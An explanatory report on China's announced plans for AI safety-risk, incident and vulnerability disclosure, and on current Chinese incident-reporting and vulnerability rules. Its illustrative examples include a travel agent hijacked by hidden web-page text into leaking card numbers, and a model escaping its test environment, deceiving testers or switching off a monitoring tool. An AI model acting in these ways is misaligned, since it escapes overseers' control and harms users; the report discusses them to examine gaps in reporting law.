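# China's planned duties to disclose AI safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities

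## What did the Chinese official announce, and how could it become law?

China has no single AI law. National laws on cybersecurity and data apply to AI companies as they do to others, ministries issue rules for particular kinds of AI service, and technical standards add detail. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services and cybersecurity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves industry standards and runs the platform that collects reports of software vulnerabilities. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning ministry.

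On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. In the same answer he said the government would push the companies that build AI systems (developers) and the companies that run them as services (operators) to disclose safety risks and to report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Chinese companies already have some reporting duties under cybersecurity rules, but Wang was describing duties aimed at AI itself. He presented no draft, and these duties are not yet legally binding.

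The case for disclosure duties starts with the fact that the company that trains or runs a model usually learns of a failure first, and sometimes nobody outside the company ever does. Regulators rely on companies to report failures so they can warn other companies and find out whether existing rules work, but companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### The briefing of 3 November

The NDRC held the briefing as part of a series on the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030. The theme was new sources of growth, and much of the briefing had little to do with safety. One of Wang's colleagues forecast that the output of emerging pillar industries would double to more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the plan. Wang is a deputy director of the NDRC's Department of Innovation and High-Tech Development, which promotes the AI industry. He ranks well below the people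 who decide which bills go to the legislature.

Zhou Yifei (2026) gives the fullest account of Wang's answer in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* ("How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs"). Zhou attended the briefing for the newspaper *National Business Daily*. Wang was asked how China would balance development and safety over the plan period, and he answered in four parts.

The official first said that China would review its experience of governing AI and accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, which would form the main framework of AI law. China would also legislate separately on data, computing power, algorithms and the most important areas of use. The government would set safety standards and ethical guidelines for the full life cycle of an AI system, from research to everyday use. Because the technology changes fast, officials would regularly evaluate the rules and adjust provisions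 that no longer fit.

The second part of his remarks covered supervision and was mostly meant to reassure businesses. He promised reasonable transition periods, predictable requirements, compliance guidance for each sector, regulatory sandboxes, and a better supply of assessment, consulting and certification services to lower compliance costs. The third part divided responsibility for preventing harm among government, industry bodies, companies and the public. The fourth dealt with AI's effects on jobs, personal rights and mental health.

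In the same briefing, Wang cited the year's AI safety incidents around the world as a reason for countries to cooperate, including by notifying one another of vulnerabilities, according to Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026).

### The sentence on disclosure

Everything Wang said about disclosure by companies fits in one sentence, which Zhou's report gives as follows.

| Chinese wording | Translation |
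|---|---|
| 将推动开发者经营者 | [The government] will push developers and operators |
| 强化风险管理意识 | to strengthen their awareness of risk management, |
| 及时披露安全风险 | to disclose safety risks promptly, |
| 主动上报安全事件和漏洞信息 | and to report safety incidents and vulnerability information upward on their own initiative. |

The main verb in Wang's statement is *tuidong* (推动), to push or promote. Officials use it for things they want to bring about, whether by persuasion, legislation or other means. Wang did not use *yingdang* (应当), "shall", which Chinese statutes normally use to impose a duty. He was stating what the government intends to get companies to do, without saying how.

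The sentence's place in Wang's answer supports the same reading. It comes in the third part, on shared responsibility, between a call for industry bodies to agree self-discipline pacts and a promise of more AI education for the public. Wang described the comprehensive law separately, in the first part. He may well expect that law to contain a disclosure duty, but he did not say that it would.

Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a news article that draws on Bloomberg, gives a stricter version. It says developers and operators "need" to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, which turns the push into a requirement. It uses one verb, *pilu* (披露, "disclose"), for all three items, so the idea of reporting upward is lost. Its Chinese word for "operators" also differs from the one in Zhou's account. The passage was most likely translated from Chinese into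 English and back.

Zhou's report is the only verbatim source for this sentence, and it is a newspaper's record, not an NDRC transcript. The surrounding text closely matches other reports. Yicai's *国家发改委：强化对人工智能就业替代风险监测预警 做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障* (2026), a news flash from 11:09 that morning, gives Wang's fourth part in the same words as Zhou for several hundred characters. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quoted the passage on legislation almost identically. This suggests that the reporters worked from a recording or a common text, and that Zhou probably quoted this sentence accurately too.

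### Risks, incidents and vulnerabilities

Wang defined none of his terms, but they have fairly settled meanings in safety work. An imaginary AI agent that books travel and pays with the user's bank card illustrates how they differ.

A safety risk is a possible harm that someone has identified before it happens. Suppose the company's tests before launch show that the agent sometimes buys tickets nobody asked for. No customer has lost anything yet, but the company knows that one could.

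An incident is an event in which the system caused harm, nearly caused it, or escaped its intended limits. It is an incident, for example, if the agent spends 8,000 yuan of a customer's money on flights she never wanted. If the bank blocks the payment, whether it still counts depends on the law, because laws differ on which near misses and minor losses they include.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. For example, a researcher might discover that hidden text on a hotel's web page can make the agent send the customer's card number to a stranger. That flaw is a vulnerability from the day the product ships, and it leads to an incident if a thief uses it.

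The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan* (安全), is also ambiguous because it means both safety and security. A "safety incident" in Wang's sentence could equally be a model that escapes its test environment or an ordinary data breach at an AI company. Existing Chinese rules deal mostly with events like data breaches, so the scope of the new duties depends a good deal on how broadly lawmakers define the word.

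### Telling a regulator or telling the public

English-language discussion tends to use "disclosure" both for reporting an event to a regulator, usually in confidence, and for telling users and the public. A confidential report lets officials spot a pattern across companies and order repairs without alerting attackers, but customers aren't told about the problem. Public disclosure lets customers protect themselves and lets outside researchers check the company's account. It also describes the problem to anyone who wants to exploit it, which is why security researchers commonly withhold the details of a flaw until a fix is ready.

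Wang used one verb for incidents and vulnerabilities and another for safety risks. For incidents and vulnerabilities he said *shangbao* (上报), literally "report upward", as a subordinate does to a superior or a company to the authorities. The word does not imply that the public would see what is reported. For safety risks he said *pilu*, the standard term in Chinese securities law for what listed companies must tell investors. In that setting it means publication, but elsewhere it can mean revealing something to a particular party.

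The most natural reading is that companies would tell users or the public about known risks, perhaps in a model's documentation, and would report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. This division is sensible because a general warning that an agent sometimes makes unwanted purchases helps users and is of little use to a thief, whereas the exact text that hijacks the agent is dangerous until the company has fixed the problem. But this reading relies heavily on two verbs in a spoken answer, and drafters could easily write something else.

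### What Wang left open

To work, a disclosure duty must specify who has to disclose, what event triggers the duty, the deadline, who receives the disclosure, and what happens to those who don't comply. Wang only partly indicated who would have to disclose and said very little about the other elements.

"Developers and operators" could cover almost everyone, from a laboratory training the most capable models to a travel agency with a chatbot. Wang mentioned no threshold for size, computing power or number of users. The phrase also leaves a gap when the developer and operator are different companies, as they often are with open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, so its developer may never hear of a failure at a firm that runs a copy. This arrangement is common in China. At an NDRC briefing on 31 July 2026, the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said Chinese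 models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Securities Times's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. A law would have to settle whether the developer, the operator or both must report, and whether the duty applies to a foreign company that runs a Chinese model abroad.

Wang did not say how serious an incident must be to require a report, whether near misses count, or whether a company must report a flaw it found and fixed itself. Those choices determine whether officials receive a few serious reports a year or thousands of trivial ones.

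The only timing Wang gave was "promptly", and he applied it only to risks. The phrase "on their own initiative" (主动) could mean that companies should report before anyone asks, which is compatible with a strict legal duty, or that reporting is voluntary. He did not say who should receive the reports. The CAC, MIIT and the regulators of sectors such as finance and transport all have a plausible claim to AI incident reports, and a company might end up filing several reports on the same event. Wang did say that government departments would work towards recognising one another's supervisory findings. If that principle extended to incident reports, a single filing could be enough. He mentioned no penalty for companies that fail to report.

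### Transition periods and sandboxes

Wang promised to set transition periods for businesses "reasonably" but did not say how long they would be. A transition period is the time between a rule's adoption and its full enforcement, which companies use to prepare to comply. For a disclosure duty, they would need staff and systems that can recognise an incident and report it in time. Even a rule adopted quickly could therefore take months or longer to produce its first reports.

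A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company may test a product under relaxed rules. Wang said the NDRC would support sandboxes for different fields, with procedures for application, testing, use and exit, and contingency plans to contain any damage. Zhou reported him as saying that the purpose is to widen the room for trial and error.

The outline of the five-year plan already calls for exploring sandboxes together with "trigger-based" supervision (触发式监管), Phoenix reported, so the idea did not begin with Wang. Under trigger-based supervision, officials leave a company alone until it crosses a preset line. Wang Jing (2026) explains in *“沙盒监管”、触发式监管*, an article for the state magazine *Banyuetan*, that both tools address the risk of stifling a new industry with strict supervision or losing control of it with loose supervision. Incident reporting would help trigger-based supervision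 work, since officials can respond to a crossed line only if somebody tells them about it.

Sandboxes are harder to reconcile with disclosure duties. Trials are partly meant to expose failures, so a company that must report each one as an incident gains little from the relaxed rules. But if failures inside a sandbox are exempt, officials running one trial may never hear about a danger found in another. A sensible scheme would have the company report to the sandbox's supervisors and have the supervisors share what they learn, but Wang described no such arrangement. Chinese scholarship offers limited help with the design. Luo and Hong note in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI* that domestic research on sandboxes had concentrated on financial technology and had not addressed generative AI.

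Pilots can still matter a great deal in China. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that local experiments in autonomous driving and financial AI had grown into national standards. A reporting form tested in one sector's sandbox in 2027 could become the model for other sectors.

### How a Chinese law is made

Only the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee can pass national laws. The NPC, China's legislature, has nearly 3,000 deputies and meets once a year, in March. The Standing Committee has fewer than 200 members, meets about every two months and passes most laws.

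Many bills start in a ministry, which writes a draft and consults other agencies. The Ministry of Justice then reviews the draft for the State Council, China's cabinet, which submits it to the Standing Committee. The legislature's own staff can also draft bills. Its Legislative Affairs Commission drafted the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both passed in 2021, so an AI law need not come from the NDRC or any other ministry.

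The Legislation Law, which governs how China makes its laws, sets the next steps. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions before voting, though two can suffice if members broadly agree. Its staff normally publish the draft for public comment for at least 30 days. The draft would show outsiders for the first time who has to report what. To pass, the bill needs the votes of a majority of all members, and the president then signs the order that promulgates the law.

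Wang's word "foundational" (基础性) could be confused with "basic laws" (基本法律), a different term for laws, such as the criminal code, that the constitution reserves for the full NPC. Nothing in Wang's wording prevents the Standing Committee from passing the AI law at one of its ordinary sessions.

Two kinds of binding rule rank below a law. The State Council can issue administrative regulations without a vote in the legislature, and these can create new duties and substantial fines. Ministries, including the NDRC, can issue departmental rules within their own fields, but the Legislation Law bars them from adding to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council measure. Where no higher rule sets a penalty, a ministry can provide only for warnings, public criticism and modest fines. A 2021 State Council notice caps these fines at 100,000 yuan in most cases,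 a small amount for a large AI company.

Within those limits, the NDRC can propose legislation, publish guidance, pay for pilots and attach conditions to its support. It can also sign rules jointly with stronger regulators, as it did in 2023, when it and five other agencies joined the CAC in issuing interim measures on generative AI services. It cannot, on its own, create the general, enforceable duty that headlines about the briefing implied. That would take action by the State Council or the legislature, or a joint rule based on an existing statute such as the Cybersecurity Law.

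### Where the AI law stands

Chinese officials have promised an AI law before. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee, but none appeared in either year. The 2025 plan no longer listed a draft and referred more loosely to legislative work on the healthy development of AI.

Officials' language became firmer again during 2026, moving within five months from "research" on legislation to a named law. In March, at the annual session of the NPC, the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up research on legislation in AI and other fields, according to Caixin's November report. On 7 July, at a press conference in Shanghai, Wang promised to accelerate legislation "in the AI field". The summary in *国家发改委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026), from the steel-industry news site 中联钢信网, links that promise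 to the misuse of data, deepfakes and leaks of private information, and does not mention disclosure by companies. By 31 July Jiang Yi, the NDRC spokesman, was talking about the legislative process for "the AI law".

Jiang also called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). These systems would need incident reports to work. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported in September that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly. When a planning ministry and a security ministry both ask for early warning, a reporting duty of some kind becomes more likely, though they may want different kinds. An agency that thinks first of national security has less reason to favour publishing the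 reports than one that wants customers to trust a growing industry.

The legislature's position is less clear. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported in April on an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission. MLex saw both new priorities and continuity with earlier policy thinking in Wang's article, which built on a 2024 speech. Scholars have also written draft AI laws, including one that AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists as not enacted.

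People also disagree about whether one big law is the right approach. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) argues for "moving fast in small steps", because the wider implications of many new things become visible only after about ten years. A comprehensive law could give every AI company the same definitions and a single place to report, but it takes longer to agree and is harder to correct. Smaller rules arrive sooner but create more overlap between agencies. Wang promised both the comprehensive law and separate legislation on particular elements and uses, with regular revision of both. A disclosure duty could therefore first appear in a narrow rule, for one sector or one type of system, well before the AI law is ready.

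On 4 November, the day after the briefing, Caixin wrote that China still had no unified national law on AI. Wang gave no date for one. The closest precedents are a rough guide to how long the Standing Committee takes to pass a bill. The Personal Information Protection Law took ten months from first reading to adoption, the Data Security Law about a year, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 about 17 months. If the Standing Committee took up an AI bill early in 2027, it would pass the law between late 2027 and mid-2028 at that pace, and any transition period would further delay when the law took effect.

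## What must AI companies in China already report after an incident?

China has no AI law yet, so its AI companies report incidents under general rules for computer networks. The most important are the Cybersecurity Law and CAC measures that set the reporting deadlines. Separate measures from 2023 cover illegal content from generative AI. These rules cover data leaks, outages and cyberattacks in detail, but provide much less guidance for cases where a model does something it shouldn't.

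### Duties under the Cybersecurity Law

China's Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and an amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. It places duties on "network operators". *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines these as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. A company that offers a chatbot online and a bank that runs one for its customers are both network operators.

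Article 27 contains the general duty to report. Every operator must have an emergency plan and, when an incident endangers cybersecurity, must activate it immediately, take remedial measures and report to the responsible authorities. "Cybersecurity" here means keeping networks stable and protecting the integrity, secrecy and availability of data. This definition largely excludes whether a program on the network gives safe answers or takes safe actions.

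Under Article 44, an operator must promptly tell both its users and the authorities if personal information leaks or may have leaked. Article 24 sets a similar duty to tell both about flaws in a product, even if nobody has exploited them.

Otherwise, the information mostly goes to the authorities, as Wang's word *shangbao* ("report upward") suggests. Authorities may use it only to protect cybersecurity, and their staff must keep trade secrets confidential. When an incident occurs, Article 57 calls for the prompt release of warnings that concern the public, but the law does not require anyone to publish a company's report.

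Article 23 also requires operators to record incidents and keep network logs for at least six months. An AI company's logs may show who connected to a server and when. The article does not mention records of what a model was asked or what it did. Investigators would need those records to explain most AI failures.

### The new article on AI

The amendment added Article 20, on AI, which is addressed entirely to the state. Under it, the state supports algorithm research and the building of data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, concludes that the article creates no direct legal obligation for most companies.

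Chinese commentators give the article more weight. China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) reported that before the vote Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, presented it as a way to balance technological development with security. The law professor Zou Xuegeng argued in *Guangming Daily* in September 2026 (English translation by Cowhig, 2026) that it put into statute a principle previously found in regulations on deepfakes and generative AI.

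Article 20 may matter more for incident reporting later than it does now. Ministry officials drafting an AI reporting rule would need a basis in higher law, and they could cite the article's passage on risk monitoring. That passage alone would be a weak basis, because it doesn't require companies to do anything.

### Fines

The amendment's immediate effect on companies is financial. The old law capped fines at 100,000 yuan for ordinary operators that neglected their protection duties, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). Article 61 now sets four tiers of penalties, which apply to failure to report under Article 27 as well as to poor security.

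| Situation | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for each responsible person (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the duty | Warning, with an optional 10,000–50,000 | None |
| Refusal to correct it, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million |

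The Library of Congress reads the top tier as applying only to operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids and payment networks whose failure could endanger the country. The text is less clear, because it also applies the tier to breaches by ordinary operators, but its only example is infrastructure losing its primary functions. An AI company outside those sectors therefore can't be sure that its fines would be capped at 2 million yuan.

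A large company can face higher fines under the Personal Information Protection Law, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The law firm Zhong Lun warns in *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* that breaching the CAC's reporting measures may also violate that law.

### Which incidents companies must report

The Cybersecurity Law requires operators to report incidents "in accordance with regulations" but sets no deadline. The CAC set deadlines in the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, issued in September 2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. The Measures apply to both foreign and domestic companies that run networks or provide online services in China. *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (Huld, 2025) notes that they clarify duties that already existed in several laws.

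To count as a cybersecurity incident, an event must both harm networks, information systems, or the data and business applications in them, and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The CAC's published answers to reporters' questions list a wide range of causes: human factors, attacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware defects, and force majeure.

An annex sorts incidents into four levels, and companies must report the top three. The lowest level, "general", covers incidents below the thresholds in this table.

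| Type of harm | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss (yuan) | 5 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Disruption of daily life, such as power, transport or shopping | 30% of a city's population, or 100,000 people | 50% of a city's population, or 1 million people | 50% of a province's population, or 10 million people |
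| Critical infrastructure stops entirely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Critical infrastructure loses its main functions | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Views of harmful content on a hacked site or platform | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

Most of these figures come from Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), which translates the annex in full. It gives 10 million people as the threshold for effects on daily life at both of the top two levels, but Huld gives 1 million for "major", which better fits the progression from level to level. A number equal to a threshold counts as reaching it.

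An incident has to cross only one of the thresholds. One that causes 5 million yuan of direct losses is "relatively large" even if the company loses no data. The annex also covers other events that seriously threaten national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. This open-ended category lets officials demand a report on something unforeseen, but a company with four hours to decide will find it hard to apply.

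JETRO expects that Japanese companies in China will seldom reach the thresholds because they hold limited amounts of data. The same is probably true of a small firm selling AI tools to factories, but the operator of a popular chatbot could reach the threshold for personal information if a single database were stolen.

### Who reports to whom, and how fast

| Who or what is involved | First report goes to | Company's or body's deadline | Onward report if the incident is major or worse |
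|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The authority protecting that infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour | To the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within half an hour |
| Central government departments and their affiliates | The department's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |
| All other network operators | The provincial CAC office | 4 hours | To the national CAC within 1 hour |

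Most AI companies belong in the last row. The one-hour limit applies when an incident involves critical infrastructure, so a model's use in a bank or power company can matter more than the kind of firm that built it. Operators must also have contracts requiring their security and maintenance contractors to report incidents to them promptly. An AI supplier that maintains part of a power company's system could therefore have to alert the company well within the hour.

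An ordinary operator has four hours to report, whether the incident affects 2 million people or 200 million. According to the CAC's answers, the half-hour and one-hour limits for more serious incidents apply to the authorities that receive the first report. Some guides, including JETRO's, list these limits as though companies had to meet them.

Accounts also differ on when the reporting period starts. In Huld's table, it starts when the incident occurs. Under China Law Library's English translation of the measures, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the operator must assess and report an incident upon becoming aware of it, and Zhong Lun also counts from detection. Counting from detection makes more sense, because companies often discover a leak weeks after the theft and would otherwise miss the deadline before they knew about the leak.

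The CAC accepts reports by hotline (12387), website, email, fax and two routes on the messaging app WeChat. A company must also follow any special reporting rules for its sector and go to the police if it suspects a crime. In industry and telecommunications, for example, MIIT's trial emergency plan for data security incidents has its own definition of an incident and its own four grades. The definition includes the illegal use of data and harm to individuals' rights, so an event may count as an incident under the plan even if it falls below the CAC's thresholds.

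### The first and final reports

The first report must name the organisation and describe the affected system. It must also give the time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far, and what the company has done about it. For a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, the company must also report the sum demanded, the payment method and the deadline.

Under the measures, companies must also report the likely course of events, a preliminary analysis of the cause, leads on possible attackers and the route they took, planned next steps, any request for help, and the steps taken to preserve the scene. Few companies would know all this within four hours, so the measures allow companies to send the basic facts first and the rest later.

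Sources differ on how long companies have to report the rest. China Law Library translates the limit as 24 hours, JETRO gives 72 hours, and Zhong Lun says only that the supplement must be timely. A cautious company would plan for 24 hours. Whichever deadline applies, companies must report important new findings promptly.

Within 30 days of finishing its response, the company must file a final report through the same channel. The report covers the cause, the emergency measures, the damage, who was responsible, what the company has corrected and what it learned. It may be more useful for AI safety than the initial report, because engineers rarely understand within hours why a complex system failed.

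### Leniency for companies that report

The authorities can reduce or waive a company's punishment if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. According to Zhong Lun, a company must meet all four conditions. Even then, the authorities don't have to be lenient. Companies that conceal an incident, or report it late, incompletely or falsely, face heavier penalties if serious harm results.

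The incentive to report is weak for a company with poor security, which fails the first condition however quickly it reports and has the most to hide. Huld warns that a filing can also trigger an investigation into wider breaches of data law, and cites a recent case involving Dior. However, the measures encourage outsiders to report significant incidents too, so a customer or researcher may call the hotline even if the company keeps quiet.

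### Illegal content from generative AI

Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, is the closest thing China has to an incident duty written for AI. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If it discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn that user or restrict the service, keep records and report that too.

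The duty has no minimum number of users or amount of damage, and no deadline in hours. Taken literally, it would require a provider to report every illegal answer it found, which is hardly workable for a service with millions of conversations a day. Providers have to report only what they discover, so a provider that looks less carefully has less to report.

Illegal content includes subversion, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and some kinds of false information, so the rule can cover a chatbot that explains how to carry out an attack, even if no hacker or data leak is involved. It doesn't cover a wrong medical answer that is dangerous but legal. The measures also exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that exists only in the laboratory.

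Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law creates a parallel duty to report prohibited material that users publish. The authorities may fine a company 50,000 yuan or more for a first failure, compared with 10,000 or more for an ordinary failure to report a cyber incident, and can close an app in serious cases. Lawmakers have evidently taken the spread of banned content at least as seriously as network breaches.

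### The emergency guide for AI services

In September 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, tried to apply these duties to generative AI services by issuing an emergency response guide. The guide has 10 categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It grades severity partly by the importance of the affected service and its data, and partly by business losses.

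Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency response* records that the December 2024 draft had four grades. Its *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency response* describes the final version as requiring immediate reporting from Level 3 up and routine reporting below that. If Level 1 is the most serious, as is usual in Chinese emergency plans, immediate reporting starts at the grade just above "general", as it does in the CAC measures.

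Much of the guide covers preparation. Providers should form a response team, hold drills, maintain libraries of sensitive keywords and set up automatic alerts. After an incident, they should investigate, restore the service, test it and review what happened. Testing is valuable for AI because a model that has stopped giving a harmful answer to one question may still give it when a user rephrases the question.

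The guide gives advice on how to comply and does not have the force of the CAC measures. Its classification builds on GB/T 20986-2023, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The CAC based its own four levels on the same standard, which is the general national standard for cybersecurity incidents.

### A leak of 12 million users' data

Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs a chatbot. At 9:00 on a Monday, an engineer finds a stolen copy of its user database for sale online. The database contains the names, phone numbers and conversations of 12 million people in China. The company is not part of the country's critical infrastructure.

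The leak passes the 10 million threshold for a major incident. The company has until 13:00 to report to the Zhejiang provincial office of the CAC. By then it will probably know which database the thief copied but not how. It can send the basic facts and add the cause later. Because someone appears to have committed a crime, the company must also contact the police.

If the report arrives at 12:30, the provincial office has until 13:30 to pass it to the national CAC. The company keeps investigating and, to be safe, sends the missing details by Tuesday lunchtime. If the company closes the breach and finishes its response on 12 March, the final report is due by 11 April.

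The company must separately notify its users under Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law. The notice must explain what leaked, why, what harm could follow, what the company has done and how people can protect themselves. The company may skip the notice if its measures effectively prevent harm, but it could hardly argue that with the database already on sale. This notice has no four-hour limit, so users could well learn of the leak days after the CAC does.

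If the thief had taken the data of 800,000 people, the incident would fall below the personal information threshold. The four-hour duty would apply only if the leak met another criterion, such as 5 million yuan in losses. The personal information rules have no such minimum, so the company would still have to notify the authorities and, in most cases, its users.

### AI failures that these rules may miss

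The AI travel agent in the previous section booked 8,000 yuan of unwanted flights. The company does not have to report this to the CAC, because no data leaked, every server worked normally, and the loss was far below the 5 million yuan threshold.

If the same fault hits 625 customers, their losses reach 5 million yuan. The company might then have a relatively large incident, since the measures recognise software defects as a cause, but only if the purchases harmed a network, its data or a "business application". The measures do not settle whether they did. One could argue that they did because the booking service malfunctioned, or that they did not because the application processed valid orders and only the customers suffered.

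Near misses are easier to classify because they cause no harm and so are not reportable incidents. If a model under test breaks out of its closed environment and engineers stop it before it does any damage, the developer does not have to report it, even though other developers would badly want to know how it got out. The same is true if a model deceives its testers or switches off a monitoring tool and someone notices before any harm is done.

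If the model escapes and enters another company's server, that company must report the intrusion if the damage crosses a threshold. It is unclear whether the model's developer must also report, because the measures focus on operators handling incidents on their own networks. The developer might therefore have no clear duty to explain what happened, even if the victim knows nothing about the model and the developer could explain it.

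Harm to a user's mental state also fits poorly into the existing reporting rules. A companion chatbot can encourage someone's despair over weeks without causing a leak or an outage, or writing anything plainly illegal. The CAC has started to address such cases. Its December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI services would require providers to have a person take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide.

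A company could still choose to report any of these events to the CAC. The official form, which JETRO reproduces, has a box for "general" incidents, which nobody has to report. The incident types on the form are malware, cyberattacks, data security, equipment failure, improper operation, hidden security risks, abnormal events, force majeure and "other". If a model didn't follow its instructions, the company would probably file the incident under "abnormal" or "other", where an official looking for AI failures would struggle to find it.

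## What must be done with a vulnerability found in China, and can it be shared abroad?

In China, a company that makes a digital product must report a newly discovered flaw to MIIT within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's product doesn't have to tell the state, but may not pass unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Officials wrote these rules in 2021 with ordinary software and hardware in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to AI models. The rules also limit the international exchange of vulnerability information that Wang called for in November 2026.

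### Who has to report a flaw

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules together on 12 July 2021. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force since 1 September 2021. Duan and Xie (2021), lawyers at Han Kun, explain that the CAC coordinates the work and MIIT manages vulnerabilities overall. According to the Chinese version of their review, the police ministry pursues people who use vulnerabilities to commit crimes.

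The regulations place different duties on three groups:

- Providers of network products, meaning hardware and software, must report flaws in their products to MIIT.
- Network operators must verify and fix flaws in their own systems, but the regulations don't require them to tell MIIT.
- People and organisations that look for flaws face limits on what they publish. Article 6 only encourages them to tell the provider, as HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* notes.

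Some English accounts overstate the legal duty to report. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) says that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government, and Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes a duty on researchers. Still, a finder who relies on the law's exact wording takes a risk. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in software worldwide that Alibaba hadn't made, and told the foundation that maintains it. MIIT heard about the flaw from other sources about two weeks later, and suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

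An AI company can belong to all three groups. It is a provider if people install its app or download its model, an operator if it runs a chatbot on its own servers, and a finder if it tests other companies' products. A company that offers its chatbot only through a website could argue that it has no "product" to report on under the 2021 regulations. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law would still require it to tell users and the authorities about flaws, but without a two-day limit.

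### From discovery to report

Take the AI travel agent from the first section, in which hidden text on a hotel's web page can extract a customer's card number. Suppose a researcher in Chengdu discovers this and tells the company. The company must have an open channel for such reports and keep logs of them for at least six months.

It must then verify the flaw immediately and assess how serious it is and whom it affects. It must also tell any other supplier whose component contains the flaw. Within two days, it must file a report on MIIT's platform, the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the report names the product, model and version, and describes the flaw's technical characteristics, the harm it could do and how widespread that harm could be.

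According to the law firm Garrigues, the company must also fix the flaw promptly, tell users about the risk and the remedy, and give them technical support. The regulations set no specific deadline for the fix and no minimum severity, although The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021) mentions only critical flaws. When the rules came out, a provider that failed to fix or report a flaw could be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

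The Chinese text sets the limit at "two days" (2日内), and The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* uses the same wording, but Lawfare and others give it as 48 hours. Chinese law normally leaves out the first day when it counts a period in days, so a company that learned of a flaw at 9:00 on Monday might have until the end of Wednesday. A cautious company would report by 9:00 on Wednesday. The two days most naturally run from when the company discovers the flaw or hears about it. The Hacker News counts them from the filing of a report, which makes little sense for a deadline to file one.

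Companies have two days to report a flaw to MIIT, longer than the four hours most have to report a serious cyber incident. But they commonly need weeks to write and test a fix, so MIIT will usually have a description of the flaw while customers are still exposed to it.

### When a finder may publish

The researcher in Chengdu normally cannot publish the flaw until the company has a fix. If she thinks the public needs to know earlier, she must assess the matter with the company and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which make their own assessment before she publishes. When she publishes, she must include the remedy or other precautions. She may not exaggerate the danger or release a tool made for attacking systems through the flaw.

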